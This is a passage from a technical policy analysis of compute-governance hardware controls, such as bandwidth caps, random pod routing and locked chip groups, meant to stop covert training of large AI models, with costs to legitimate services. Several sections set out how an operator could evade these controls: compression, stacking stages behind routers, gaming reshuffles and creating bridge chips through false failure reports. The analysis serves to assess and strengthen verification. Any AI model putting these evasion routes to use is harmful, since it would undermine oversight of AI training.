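Lucid Computing's traffic-shaping design is meant to make such relays useless. Each pod is a rack of 72 GB200 GPUs, enough to run a model with 6 trillion weights, which is the company's estimate of the size of Anthropic's Claude Fable. A limiter holds each pod's outside traffic to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute. The pods cannot contact one another. A router sends each incoming request to a random pod in a group of at least 100.

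A pod returns its output to the sender of the request, so a relay can easily collect it. But the relay can't control which pod receives the next message. If only one pod in 16 holds the layers that come next, the relay has to send the same activations 16 times on average before they reach a suitable pod. The failed attempts also use up incoming bandwidth at the pods that receive them.

The router works only if pods have no other way to obtain data. If a pod could open its own internet connections, it could fetch activations from an address agreed in advance. Lucid Computing would therefore run web searches and other tools outside the pod and send the results back through the router as new requests.

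Random routing would be a serious obstacle for a system like Pluralis-8B. The relay has to find a pod with the right layers. It also has to return each gradient to the machine that processed the token in the forward pass, because the copies of a stage have slightly different weights.

### A cap 1,800 times looser per GPU

Lucid Computing's cap allows each GPU 1.7 MB/s, while Scher and Thiergart's allows each H100 about 1 KB/s. The ratio is about 1,800, and it has five causes:

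| Cause | Scher and Thiergart | Lucid Computing | Effect on the cap per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens a pod can read per second | 40,000 | 450,000 | 11 times |
| Bytes per token of text | 2.1 | 4 | 1.9 times |
| Allowance for images | None | Up to 60 MB/s in total | 33 times |
| Margin above the estimated need | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 1.4 times |
| GPUs per pod | 128 | 72 | 1.8 times |

Newer chips and models explain only the first row. Images account for the largest part of the difference.

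The cap is also looser because Lucid Computing wants to stop only the training of models too large for one rack. Its calculations are for a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times the permitted size. Training such a model takes at least 480 TB of memory if each weight needs 8 bytes, as the company assumes. A rack has 13.5 TB of GPU memory, or 30.5 TB including the host processors' memory. One copy of the model would therefore occupy 36 racks, or 16 if the developer also used the host processors' memory.

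DiLoCo would not remove the problem, because each DiLoCo site would consist of 16 to 36 pods that would have to exchange activations and gradients in every training step.

### The slowdown formula

Lucid Computing's appendix calculates how much longer the 60-trillion-weight model would take to train under these restrictions. Claude generated the appendix, and the company is developing the design it assesses, so the assumptions need checking as well as the arithmetic. The formula is:

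I ≥ τ₀ × 2(S − 1) × b / (f × β)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| I | Slowdown factor | The result |
| τ₀ | Tokens per second for each pod without the restrictions | 12,000 |
| S | Number of pipeline stages | 16 or 36 |
| b | Bytes per vector | 32,768 (16,384 values of 2 bytes) |
| f | Share of pods that hold a given stage | 1/15.7 or 1/35.6 |
| β | Cap in each direction | 125,000,000 bytes per second |

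The value of τ₀ is a rack's computing speed, 2.88 × 10^17 operations per second, divided by the 2.4 × 10^13 operations each token requires. The share f is the rack's memory divided by the 480 TB one copy needs.

S stages have S − 1 boundaries between them, and each token crosses every boundary twice, once in each direction, which makes 2(S − 1) × b bytes of useful traffic per token. Only a share f of the messages reach a suitable pod, so the pods receive 1/f times as many bytes in total. The cap therefore limits training to f × β / (2(S − 1) × b) tokens per second for each pod. The slowdown is τ₀ divided by this speed.

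With 16 stages and no compression, the capped speed is about 8 tokens per second for each pod, a slowdown factor of about 1,500. Using only GPU memory raises the number of stages to 36 and the factor to about 7,800. Fourfold compression with the extra memory reduces the factor to about 370, which the appendix treats as a conservative minimum. The appendix also considers eightfold compression with an unusually narrow model, which would reduce the factor to about 140.

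The arithmetic is correct, and several assumptions favor the developer. For example, the calculation ignores breakdowns and the time that stages spend waiting for their first input. But the assumption about compression is out of date. Pluralis and Aboudib and colleagues have pre-trained models with reductions of 100 times or more, and the formula is very sensitive to this:

| Reduction in traffic | Slowdown with random routing | Slowdown if routing loses its effect |
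|---|---|---|
| None | 1,500 | 94 |
| 4 times | 370 | 24 |
| 8 times | 190 | 12 |
| 50 times (Pluralis-8B, relative to 2-byte values) | 30 | 1.9 |
| 100 times | 15 | None |

All the rows assume 16 stages. The last two are optimistic for the developer, because the model in the appendix has about 7,000 times as many weights as Pluralis-8B, the largest model trained with such compression.

Janson and colleagues' results also suggest that compression could do considerable damage. Still, a developer facing a 370-fold slowdown would have good reason to accept some damage in exchange for a run 12 or 25 times as fast.

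The developer could also choose a model that does more calculation for each token. The model in the appendix uses about 4 trillion of its 60 trillion weights for each token. Using 8 trillion would double the calculation without adding traffic, and so halve the slowdown factor. The run would not finish sooner, but chips that would otherwise sit idle would do the extra calculation, which could make the model better.

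A tighter cap would restore much of the lost margin. A cap of 2 MB/s, which is enough for text alone, would make every slowdown about 62 times as large. Even if traffic were compressed 100-fold and routing were useless, the slowdown factor would be 59. However, image requests would have to move to other, more closely supervised pods.

### Ways around the router

Random routing accounts for a factor of about 16 in these results, so a developer would try hard to defeat it. Lucid Computing sees the most important risk as an operator choosing which pods sit behind which router. The operator could put the same stage on all 100 or more pods in a group, so that any pod the router picked would be suitable. The slowdown with fourfold compression would then fall from 370 to about 24, which the appendix rounds to 25. With 16 stages, this takes at least 1,600 pods, or 115,200 GPUs.

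Lucid Computing's remedy is for auditors to assign pods to routers at random and reshuffle them regularly. After each reshuffle, the operator would have to load the right stage onto every pod again, which takes 30 to 70 hours at 125 MB/s. The company suggests that even a weekly reshuffle would be a heavy burden, but an operator who spent 68 of the week's 168 hours reloading could train for the other 100. The overall slowdown would then be a factor of about 40, far below 370. To prevent this, auditors would have to reshuffle the pods every two or three days.

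In the appendix's example, a run of about 10^27 operations would occupy 440 unrestricted racks for three months. With a 370-fold slowdown, 10,000 restricted racks would need about four years to finish it, at a cost of $50 billion to $100 billion in lost computing time. With a 40-fold slowdown, they would need a little over five months.

The formula also assumes that a relay must fix the contents of its message before the router chooses a pod. If a pod could reply with its stage number while the request was still open, the relay could send it activations for that stage without waste. To prevent this, the router would have to receive each request in full before choosing a pod, and accept no further input on the same connection.

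Letting pods take breaks when they are under heavy load could create a similar loophole. Lucid Computing suggests that a pod could request a break of perhaps 10 seconds from the router. If many pods could do this at once, those with the wrong stage could take breaks so that the router would choose among suitable ones. The company would therefore limit how many pods can take a break at the same time.

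The design was untested when it was published. Lucid Computing planned to build a working version at a partner's data center and let others attack it.

### Models that the design leaves alone

The large slowdown factors apply to a model ten times the permitted size. A copy of a model only twice the permitted size, with vectors of the same width, would fit on four racks. The formula then gives a slowdown factor of about 300 without compression and 74 with fourfold compression.

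The design does not prevent training within a single pod if the model fits there, as Lucid Computing acknowledges. At 8 bytes per weight, a rack could train a model with up to 1.7 trillion weights using its GPU memory, or 3.8 trillion if it also used the host processors' memory. By the appendix's figures, the rack could perform 10^24 operations in 40 days. The design also does not cover fine-tuning or reinforcement learning within one pod. The company would leave those to a later system that checks workloads by repeating part of the computation.

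The cap and the router probably would not prevent many pods from training such a model together efficiently, although Lucid Computing maintains that they would. When every pod holds a full copy, all of them need the same averaged update, so it hardly matters which pod the router picks. The remaining obstacle is the cap. With the savings that Scher and Thiergart assumed for low-communication training, a pod of 128 H100s needs 13.1 MB/s to help train Llama 405B. Lucid Computing's rack is nearly six times as fast and would need about 75 MB/s, well within its allowance of 125 MB/s.

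## A failed chip in a locked pod: repairs and cloud rescheduling

A limit that ties fast links to particular chips has to work even when chips break. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives an unusually detailed record of how often this happens. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 405B on 16,384 H100s. The table scales that rate to a pod of 128 chips running for a year.

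| Cause | Interruptions in 54 days | Per year for 128 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU | 148 | 7.8 |
| GPU's main memory | 72 | 3.8 |
| Other GPU faults | 48 | 2.5 |
| Software bugs | 54 | 2.9 |
| Network switches and cables | 35 | 1.8 |
| Host maintenance | 32 | 1.7 |
| Everything else | 30 | 1.6 |

The top two rows come to 220 faults in about 2,424 chip-years, or 9% per chip per year. A pod of 128 would have 11.6 such faults a year. (Meta prints the share of faulty GPUs as 30.1%, but 148 out of 419 is 35%, so the counts are the safer guide.)

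*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a job on about 32,000 GPUs in a later Meta cluster had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, compared with 3.8 in the Llama run. At the lower rate, a pod of 128 GPUs, with eight per server, would have about 13 interruptions a year, roughly four of them from the GPU's processor or main memory. *LLM360 K2* (2025) describes hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs, which would be about 14 a year for 128.

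### Interruptions and dead chips

Many interruptions leave the chip intact. *From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) attributes 41% of the fault tickets in a ByteDance cluster to hardware and 46% to software. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) found that about a fifth of NVLink errors left the GPU needing a reset, which does not require a new part.

Other faults do need repair. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. If IBM was counting servers, a pod of 16 servers would have four to ten failures a year.

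For a locked pod, the relevant failure rate is how many chips the owner has to replace. Meta tracks hardware swaps separately from training failures, according to *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (2026), but public figures on swaps are scarce. The examples below assume that four chips in a 128-chip pod fail permanently each year. This estimate is probably too high because it treats every processor or memory fault in Salpekar and colleagues' data as permanent.

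Racks that link 72 GPUs may be less reliable than eight-GPU servers. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (Arfeen, Gopireddy et al., 2025) predicts more failures because the racks contain more memory and cables. In August 2025, early in the product's life, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) reported that the copper backplane joining the GPUs in NVIDIA's GB200 racks was still unreliable after extensive testing, and that the tools for diagnosing it were poor. A bad backplane can make a healthy chip look broken, so even an honest owner may ask to replace the wrong part.

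### The price of a permanent lock

If nobody can change the pod's list of member chips, the simplest response to a dead chip is to carry on without it. At four failures a year, a pod of 128 would have about 113 chips left after four years. The loss is greater if the training software can only use complete servers, because one dead chip leaves the seven healthy chips in its server idle.

One dead chip in a large rack can leave many working chips idle. Arfeen and colleagues calculate that when software splits each layer of a model across 64 GPUs, losing 0.1% of the GPUs makes 6% of the cluster unavailable. They propose letting the damaged group continue with fewer chips and a smaller share of the work. In simulations, this kept the training slowdown to about 3%, even with many failures.

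Owners can also buy spares, and many already do. NVIDIA recommends running 64 of a rack's 72 GPUs and keeping eight in reserve, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Data Centers Need High Reliability Semiconductors*. Google Cloud's *A developer’s guide to architecting reliable GPU infrastructure at scale* says companies can end up buying 10% to 20% more hardware than they need. In *DumpsterCluster*, Cao, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran language models for a year on a pod of 128 second-hand V100s, NVIDIA chips from 2018. They provided 10% extra GPUs, even after stress-testing the chips and removing the unsuitable ones.

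In an ordinary data center, a spare can replace a failed chip anywhere, but each locked pod needs its own reserve. Over four years, a pod would lose 16 chips on average. If failures are independent, it would need 23 spares for a 95% chance of staying at full strength. If 782 pods shared a reserve, they would need little more than 16 spares per pod. Three extra servers would give each locked pod 24 spares. At Patel and Nishball's price of $190,000 per server, they would add $570,000, or 19%, to the cost of the pod.

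Spares inside a pod can also disrupt its layout. *Morphlux* (2025) describes racks of 64 chips in a 4 × 4 × 4 grid. Reserving one server as a spare shrinks the usable grid to 4 × 4 × 3, so the rack no longer fits together with others for larger jobs.

Replacing the whole pod to restore one chip would cost $3.0 million for 16 servers, or $4.0 million with networking and storage, while that chip's share of the price is about $24,000. No owner would do that after a single failure. They would keep using the pod until further failures made it too small to be worth running.

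### Approving a replacement

O'Gara and colleagues expect replacing failed chips to be particularly difficult for the Fixed Set. Updating a pod's list requires removing the old chip, confirming that the new one is genuine and belongs to no other pod, and getting every remaining chip to adopt the new list.

Removing the old chip is the hardest part. A working chip can sign a final message and then destroy its private key, but a dead one can't, so the procedure shouldn't depend on the old chip. The other 127 members could each delete its public key, change their encryption keys and sign a receipt. The authority would enroll the new chip only after collecting all 127 receipts. Otherwise, the owner could withhold the update from some members, which would keep their fast links to the old chip. Each member's list of public keys would also need a number that can only increase, so that the owner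 couldn't restore an earlier list.

| Who approves | Evidence that the old chip has gone | Rough delay | Trust required | Main abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody, because the factory enrolled spares | Receipts from the other members | Minutes | The factory | Running the spares as extra chips |
| The manufacturer | Receipts and the owner's report | Minutes to a day | The manufacturer and its government | False reports, or a stolen signing key |
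| A quorum of treaty parties | Receipts and the owner's report | Days or weeks, unless automated | Enough honest parties | Blocking repairs to gain leverage |
| Inspectors on site | The chip itself | Days to a month | The inspectors | Substituting another part for the old chip |

The delays are estimates. For comparison, Arfeen and colleagues assume an ordinary hardware repair takes three to five days, but think it may take longer when parts are in high demand.

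The supplier would enroll spares at the factory by storing the keys of 152 chips in each member of the pod, but the members would allow fast links among only 128 at a time. After a failure, they would permanently remove the dead chip from their lists and admit the next spare. The owner would not need anyone's permission, and falsely reporting a failure would gain the owner very little because the pod could never use more than its original 152 chips. The members would have to enforce the limit of 128, or the owner would run all 152 from the first day.

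To get a certificate from the manufacturer, the owner would send it a fault report and the identity of a new chip. The manufacturer would check in a register that the new chip had never belonged to another pod, then sign an order to remove the old one. After receiving the receipts, it would sign a second order to admit the replacement. Computers could do all of this in minutes. But the fault report comes from the owner's machines, and anyone who stole the signing key could merge pods at will.

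Several treaty parties could sign both orders together, using the kind of quorum proposed for FlexHEG updates, so that one stolen key would not be enough to authorize them. But 100,000 chips would produce about nine failures a day, so the parties would have to automate routine approvals, and their computers would still depend on the owner's fault reports. The parties would also see how many chips a rival had lost, which the rival might consider sensitive.

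Inspectors could instead supervise a physical exchange. After a technician removes the old chip, the inspectors would compare its markings with the factory's records and take it away. They would then connect their own device to the pod to enroll the new chip and collect receipts from the pod's other chips. This method is best when the old chip is too damaged to sign a message.

Monthly visits by inspectors would be enough. A dead chip would wait about two weeks to be exchanged, and the pod would be missing 0.17 chips on average, or 1.3 (about 1% of the pod) if each failure idled a whole server. A site with 100,000 chips would need roughly 260 exchanges a month, which would be a lot of work for inspectors but not impossible.

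Slow repairs matter much more in a giant cluster than in a small pod. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that a job on 100,000 GPUs fails every 18 minutes, and recovery can take ten of those minutes. A job on a pod of 128 GPUs would stop only about once every four weeks.

### A failed chip that still works

Owners often have legitimate reasons to retire a chip that still runs. *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes a cluster whose operators exclude machines that have failed before, because they are more likely to fail again, even after repair. A server with numerical errors may also do most of its calculations correctly. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions to seven servers with such errors, including silent ones, and some of those investigations took days.

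An authority therefore can't assume that a "failed" chip is useless. If every member has removed it, the owner has gained only a chip without fast links. If some members still accept it, the pod has grown by one chip. Twelve false reports in a year would expand a pod of 128 chips to 140, which would hardly change what it could train.

A greater danger is that the owner could use replacements to join pods together. The owner could report a healthy chip in one pod as failed, have it enrolled in a second pod, and stop the removal order from reaching some of its old partners. The chip would then have fast links to both pods and could relay gradients between them. In the Fixed Set example, eight of these bridge chips per pod could send the Llama 405B gradient in two seconds. With twelve approved replacements a year, an owner could create eight bridge chips in eight months.

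A limit on the number of replacements is therefore too weak to be the main protection. Never letting a retired chip join another pod would be safer. Honest owners could no longer move healthy chips out of a badly damaged pod, but they could keep using those chips where they were.

Counting replacements could still help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose each pod were allowed eight replacements a year without an inspection. If pods averaged four failures a year, about 2% of honest pods (17 out of 782) would exceed the limit by chance, and inspectors could check those in person. But the total number of failures across all pods would be poor evidence of cheating. One fake failure per pod would raise the total by only 25%, whereas Arfeen and colleagues cite a cluster of 16,000 A100s whose failure rate varied sevenfold.

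Requiring the owner to return the old part removes most of the incentive to cheat, because the owner must then give up an old chip to get each new one. An honest owner would lose little resale value. According to Cao and colleagues, a working A100 that cost $12,000 at launch sold for $1,900 in March 2026, and a V100 for $60.

A state might object to handing over a chip that had processed secret data. The chip's main memory loses its contents without power, but its permanent storage could still hold keys. Both sides could instead watch a machine shred the chip on site. They would first have to check that it was the right chip, which is difficult if it no longer responds. A tamper-evident mark recorded at the factory would help.

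### How clouds regroup working chips

Cloud companies also regroup chips that haven't failed. According to NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management*, an administrator can divide a rack of 72 GPUs into partitions with no NVLink connection to one another. A partition can contain any of the rack's servers, and each GPU belongs to only one partition at a time. Moving a GPU to another partition takes a few commands and a reset.

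NVIDIA lets administrators define a partition either by the identity of its chips or by their position in the rack (NVIDIA, 2025). A lock based on position would simplify repairs, because any approved chip in the right slot would qualify, and the number of slots would still limit the pod's size. But the owner controls the switch software that reports which slot a chip is in, so those reports may not be trustworthy.

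A cloud's tenants can regroup chips too, using NVIDIA's software to create and delete partitions and reassign their own GPUs. NVIDIA's *Running AI Workloads on Rack-Scale Supercomputers* describes groups that the system creates when a job is submitted and dissolves when the job ends.

A lock around the whole rack would leave all these functions intact, because an NVLink partition cannot extend beyond the GPUs that NVLink connects. It would block jobs that need several racks and prevent operators from replacing a busy or broken server with one from another rack. *TrainMover* (2024) reports that operators of shared clusters often reassign servers to keep a job's machines close together and avoid network congestion.

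Google's AI chips, TPUs, depend more heavily on regrouping. *TPU v4* (Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues, 2023) describes a machine of 4,096 chips in blocks of 64. The blocks are connected by 48 optical switches, whose tiny mirrors can change a connection in milliseconds. To run a job on 256 chips, the scheduler can combine any four free blocks and skip those with a fault. The previous generation needed 256 idle chips next to one another. *Throughput-Optimized Networks at Scale* (2026) reports that Google has kept the 64-chip blocks and optical switches through its TPU 8t, for jobs on up to 8,192 chips.

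The optical switches also help the machine tolerate failures. With fixed connections, the host processors had to be available 99.9% of the time for the machine to do a reasonable amount of useful work, but with the switches 99% was enough for most job sizes.

Suppose Google had to lock its blocks into permanent groups of four. No job could use more than 256 chips, and if one block in every group was busy or broken, no customer could start a 256-chip job even though three-quarters of the machine was free. In Jouppi and colleagues' sample from one day in November 2022, about 73% of jobs used 256 chips or fewer, but those jobs occupied only about a sixth of the chips in use if the percentages count every job equally.

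An adjustable cap would interfere less, because chips could form a new group for each job as long as the group stayed under the cap. For TPUs, the optical switches would be a convenient place to enforce the cap, since the fast links between blocks pass through them. But Google programs those switches, so another government would need a way to verify their settings.

### Outages and refused repairs

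If the existing list remains valid during an outage at the approving service, the pod can keep running and the owner only has to wait longer for new chips. Requiring approval at every restart would be much riskier, because a 128-chip pod would restart about 13 times a year and any of those restarts could fall during an outage.

The authority could also pressure the owner by refusing to approve repairs, but this would take effect slowly. At four failures a year, a pod would lose about 9% of its chips in three years, or 25% at the higher failure rate from the Llama run. An expiring FlexHEG license, by contrast, could stop every chip within about three months. A state might therefore be more willing to accept a lock that required approval only for repairs than an expiring license, especially if it already had factory-enrolled spares.

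The authority would have much more power if it also had to approve other equipment. The government's Fixed Set example included host processors and network cards. Based on the Llama figures, faults in these parts and in switches or cables would interrupt a 128-chip pod about 2.3 times a year. If a pod depended on a single switch and the authority refused to approve a replacement, all 128 chips could lose their connections at once.

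The owner should therefore be free to replace cables, power supplies and any other part that never holds the decryption keys. For parts that do hold them, the authority could issue a few replacement approvals in advance, perhaps four per pod each year. The owner could then make a year's typical repairs even if the authority stopped cooperating. The rule against enrolling retired chips elsewhere would still apply.

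## Legitimate work that needs wide links: inference, fine-tuning and scientific computing

The bandwidth caps proposed so far are based on the assumption that a pod running a finished model exchanges little with the outside except text. That is true only if the pod can do the whole job alone. Large AI services spread one model over many servers and move intermediate results between them, so how much a cap harms these services depends on which of those servers share a pod.

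### How DeepSeek serves its models

DeepSeek splits inference into two stages. In the prefill stage, the model reads the user's prompt, processing many tokens at once. In the decode stage, it writes the answer one token at a time. The stages run on separate groups of GPUs because prefill needs mostly arithmetic and decode needs mostly fast memory.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* describes prefill groups of 32 H800s in four servers and decode groups of 320 H800s in 40 servers, where each decode GPU holds one expert. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes a later layout with decode groups of 144 GPUs in 18 servers. Each GPU holds two of the experts the router chooses from, plus a copy of the shared expert that processes every token.

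Spreading a model's experts across more GPUs makes decoding more efficient. At every step, each GPU has to read its experts' weights from memory, even if only a few tokens need them. When each GPU holds fewer experts and more users share the group of GPUs, each read serves more tokens.

Spreading a model's experts across servers creates heavy traffic between them. By Zhao and colleagues' figures, each token's activations go to nine experts in each of 61 layers, at one byte per value on the way out and two on the way back. That comes to about 11.5 MB for every token the model writes, while the token itself is about two bytes. At Scher and Thiergart's cap of 125 KB/s, sending 11.5 MB would take a minute and a half. Even 1 GB/s is far too little. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), each 1 GB/s of bandwidth can keep up with 6.1 trillion operations per second, which is less than 1% of an H100's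 speed.

A decode group therefore has to fit inside one pod. DeepSeek's later layout needs at least 176 GPUs for one prefill group and one decode group. That fits in the US government's example pod of 256 but not in Scher and Thiergart's pod of 128.

DeepSeek chose these large groups for efficiency, but smaller ones also work. The default setup in vLLM's *DeepSeek R1* runs the whole model on eight H200s. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports a test on 96 H100s, with separate prefill and decode, that generated 22,300 tokens per second per server. DeepSeek's *open infra index* reports an average of 14,800 for its own service. The smaller group is not necessarily better, because the test used 2,000-token prompts and DeepSeek's figure comes from real traffic, but a pod of 128 can evidently serve this model well.

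Much smaller pods would lose more performance. *Scalable Synthesis of distributed LLM workloads through Symbolic Tensor Graphs* (2025) models 144 GPUs divided into groups of 36, 72 or 144, and finds that larger groups decode faster. The research firm SemiAnalysis reports that separating the two stages of inference and spreading experts across many GPUs can considerably improve performance per dollar. Neither source measured how much performance a real service would lose by shrinking its groups from 144 GPUs to 128 or 72, so any estimate of that loss is a guess.

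### Moving the key-value cache

To write a new token, the model compares it with every earlier token. Each layer does this using two lists of numbers per earlier token, called the key and the value. Recalculating them for every new token would waste a lot of computation, so the servers store them in a key-value cache. If prefill and decode run on different machines, the cache for the whole prompt has to move from the prefill machine to the decode machine.

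The cache is far larger than the text. Zhao and colleagues report a cache of 516 KB per token for Llama 405B and 70 KB for DeepSeek-V3. For a prompt of 128,000 tokens, about the length of a long novel, *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026) puts Llama's cache at 66.1 GB. Newer models need much less. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 890 bytes per token, excluding a small extra cache for the most recent tokens.

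| Data for 128,000 tokens | Size | At 50 GB/s (one network card) | At 1 GB/s | At 125 MB/s | At 125 KB/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 405B cache | 66.1 GB | 1.3 seconds | 66 seconds | 9 minutes | 6 days |
| DeepSeek-V3 cache | 9.0 GB | 0.2 seconds | 9 seconds | 72 seconds | 20 hours |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cache | 114 MB | 2 milliseconds | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds | 15 minutes |
| The text itself | 272 KB | under 0.01 milliseconds | 0.3 milliseconds | 2 milliseconds | 2 seconds |

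These times are for a single prompt, and a busy service handles many at once. Each of DeepSeek's servers read 73,700 tokens per second on average, including tokens whose cache it already had. At 70 KB per token, a four-server prefill group would send out 21 GB/s. A cap that allowed this would be useless, since the pod could send Llama 405B's 810 GB gradient in 39 seconds. With the newest cache format and the same reading speed, the traffic would fall to 262 MB/s, still twice what Lucid Computing would allow a whole rack.

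The practical solution is to run prefill and decode in the same pod, so that the cache never crosses the pod's boundary. The operator loses some flexibility, because a pod with too many prompts to process could not borrow prefill servers from another pod.

### Stored caches and shared disks

Services also keep caches after the answer is finished. If the user replies, or another request begins with the same text, the server can load the cache from disk instead of processing that text again. DeepSeek keeps the main part of the cache for at least 72 hours. Its storage system delivers more than 40 GiB/s (43 GB/s) to a single server at peak for these lookups. In a test with 180 machines, it delivered 6.6 TiB/s in total.

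A storage network outside the pods would need an exemption from the cap, but pods could then use it to exchange gradients, which would defeat the cap. One server writing at 43 GB/s could save Llama 405B's gradient in 19 seconds. DeepSeek already uses the same storage system for checkpoints, the saved copies of a model in training, so the software for storing such files exists.

Disks inside each pod avoid this problem, as long as a returning user reaches the pod that holds the cache. Scher and Thiergart's design allows this, but Lucid Computing's does not because its random routing prevents any lasting association between a user and a pod.

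### Agents that resend everything

Lucid Computing wants each pod to answer only inference requests. An AI agent, which works through a task by calling tools, would have to run those tools outside the pod and send each result back as a new request with the full history attached.

Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and documents and calls tools 50 times, adding 2,000 tokens each time. With a stored cache, the model reads at most 120,000 tokens in total. Without one, it reads the whole growing history 51 times, for a total of about 3.6 million tokens, or about 30 times as many.

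The whole task involves sending only about 14 MB of text, but at the 450,000 tokens per second that Lucid Computing assumes for a rack, reading it takes eight seconds of the rack's time instead of 0.3. If each reply is 500 tokens long, writing all of them takes another quarter of a second in either case. The rack could complete only about a sixteenth as many of these tasks. The example is invented and the speeds are Lucid Computing's estimates, but any long task with many tool calls would be affected in the same way. The operator would pay for the extra racks, and customers would pay higher prices.

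Lucid Computing says its cap should be "operationally invisible to a compliant operator". That may be true of the bandwidth, because Lucid's calculation includes resent text, but the operator would readily notice the extra computing needed to process that text again. Fetching stored caches from outside would avoid little of this work. Even at 890 bytes of cache per token, the cap would let in caches for only 140,000 tokens per second, a third of the rate at which the rack can reprocess text.

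A tighter cap with no random routing would be a better trade-off for agents. Users could return to the same pod and its cache, and a text-only cap of 2 MB/s would still slow training of Lucid Computing's example model 59-fold, even with 100-fold compression.

### Images, embeddings and new models

Image services strain a bandwidth cap in both directions. In DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's service, separate machines turn each picture into vectors for the language model. The model's published dimensions imply that the largest picture becomes 1,024 vectors of 5,120 values each, or 10 MB at two bytes per value. These machines should sit inside the pod so that only the compressed picture has to cross its boundary.

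The best evidence on outgoing image traffic is the Azure prototype, in which two A100s peaked at 700 KB/s. If 128 H100s only generated such images, each at three times the speed of an A100, they would send about 134 MB/s, ten times what Scher and Thiergart thought low-communication training would need. Stronger image compression would reduce this traffic, but a cap that accommodates a pod devoted to images would probably be too loose to stop training.

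Search services have a similar problem on a smaller scale. They use embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and Lucid Computing estimates that a rack producing them would send up to 10 MB/s, 80 times the 125 KB/s cap. The cap would therefore hamper companies that sell image generation or search, but would barely affect those that run text chatbots.

Operators need a high-bandwidth window only occasionally to load a new model, but some change what their servers do every day. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism*, which reproduces DeepSeek's account, reports that DeepSeek moves servers from inference to research and training at night. Inference used 278 servers at the daily peak and about 227 on average. If every server had to remain in an inference-only pod, an average of 51 (18%) would be idle unless DeepSeek found other requests for them to answer.

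### Permitted fine-tuning and research

A cap does not affect small fine-tuning jobs if the pod's owner may run training software in it, but fine-tuning a large model can take more memory than a pod has. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the larger V4 model, has 1.6 trillion weights. At 14 bytes per weight, adjusting all of them takes 22.4 TB, the memory of 280 H100s, which is more than even a 256-chip pod contains. A company adapting this model would have to train only a small adapter with LoRA or obtain an exception.

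Lucid Computing's rule is much harsher, because it would remove fine-tuning of any size from the pods. The company expects ordinary text services to need only "modest reengineering", but it has not fully analyzed the burden. Among the activities it expects to suffer are interactive debugging, installing software as needed and experimental low-level code. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use many chips for experiments instead of final training runs, and say they did not test such experiments. Universities and small companies would probably bear most of this burden, since they are less likely to own a second cluster outside the restrictions.

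Checkpoints also need storage inside the pod. For a model with 70 billion weights, a full checkpoint is about 840 GB at 12 bytes per weight. Sending it out takes 14 minutes at 1 GB/s, almost two hours at 125 MB/s, and 78 days at 125 KB/s. Local disks are a cheap way to avoid this delay, but the checkpoints on them would be lost if the whole pod burned or was stolen.

### Weather and physics simulations

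Chips running a scientific simulation must exchange more than short text messages. A weather model, for example, divides the atmosphere into a grid, and each chip calculates one region. After every time step, chips with neighboring regions exchange the values along their shared edges.

None of the bandwidth proposals includes measurements of this traffic, but a rough calculation indicates its scale. Suppose eight pods of 128 H100s share a global weather model that has columns of air 3 km apart, with 100 levels per column and ten 4-byte values per level. If each pod exchanges a strip three columns wide along its border, it sends about 128 MB per step. A ten-day forecast in 20-second steps has 43,200 steps, so the exchanges alone would take an hour and a half at 1 GB/s, 12 hours at 125 MB/s, and 1.4 years at 125 KB/s.

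The whole simulated atmosphere takes up only 227 GB in this example, so it would fit in one pod. The forecast could run there without sending data across the pod's boundary, but it could take up to eight times as long, and a late forecast is much less useful.

Other simulation methods rearrange the entire grid among the chips, and a bandwidth cap would slow them far more. If the weather model did this once per step, each pod would send 25 GB per step. At 1 GB/s, the ten-day forecast would take 12 days.

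The rule would burden national weather services and research laboratories, although they are not its target. A regulator could not exempt them by chip type, because the same GPUs can run simulations and train AI models.

### The price of exceptions

Each way of relieving these users also gives something to a state that wants to train secretly.

| Remedy | Work it helps | What a cheater gains | Who bears the cost |
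|---|---|---|---|
| Pods of 256 H100s instead of 128 | DeepSeek's layout, larger fine-tuning jobs | One pod reaches 10^24 operations in four months instead of eight | Other parties, who accept more risk |
| Looser limit on incoming data only | Model loading, pictures sent by users | Updates from other pods arrive faster | Image services and simulations, which remain restricted |
| Licenses for open links | Simulations, large fine-tuning jobs | About 10^24 operations for every 29,000 H100-days | Applicants, who wait for approval |
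| Supervised open clusters | Everything | Training at full speed if supervision fails | The owner, who has to reveal more |

Larger pods are the simplest remedy. Doubling a pod's size doubles both how fast it can train alone and the size of the model it can hold. Going from 128 to 256 chips seems a reasonable concession if it saves large services from redesigning their systems, though LMSYS's result suggests that many could manage with 128.

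Separate limits on incoming and outgoing bandwidth weaken the cap less, because a strict outgoing limit is enough to obstruct training across pods. A looser incoming limit would help SparseLoCo most, since downloads are its larger obstacle, but the outgoing limit would still apply.

Licensing wide links for only a few hours a day would not necessarily limit training to those hours. A forecast that used 1,024 H100s for an hour and a half each day would take up about 23,000 chip-days in a year, not quite enough for 10^24 operations. But the pods could exchange training updates while the links were open, then train separately until the next day. Over the whole year, the same chips could perform 1.3 × 10^25 operations. A license should therefore cover a separate cluster that does only the approved work, and somebody would have to check what it runs.

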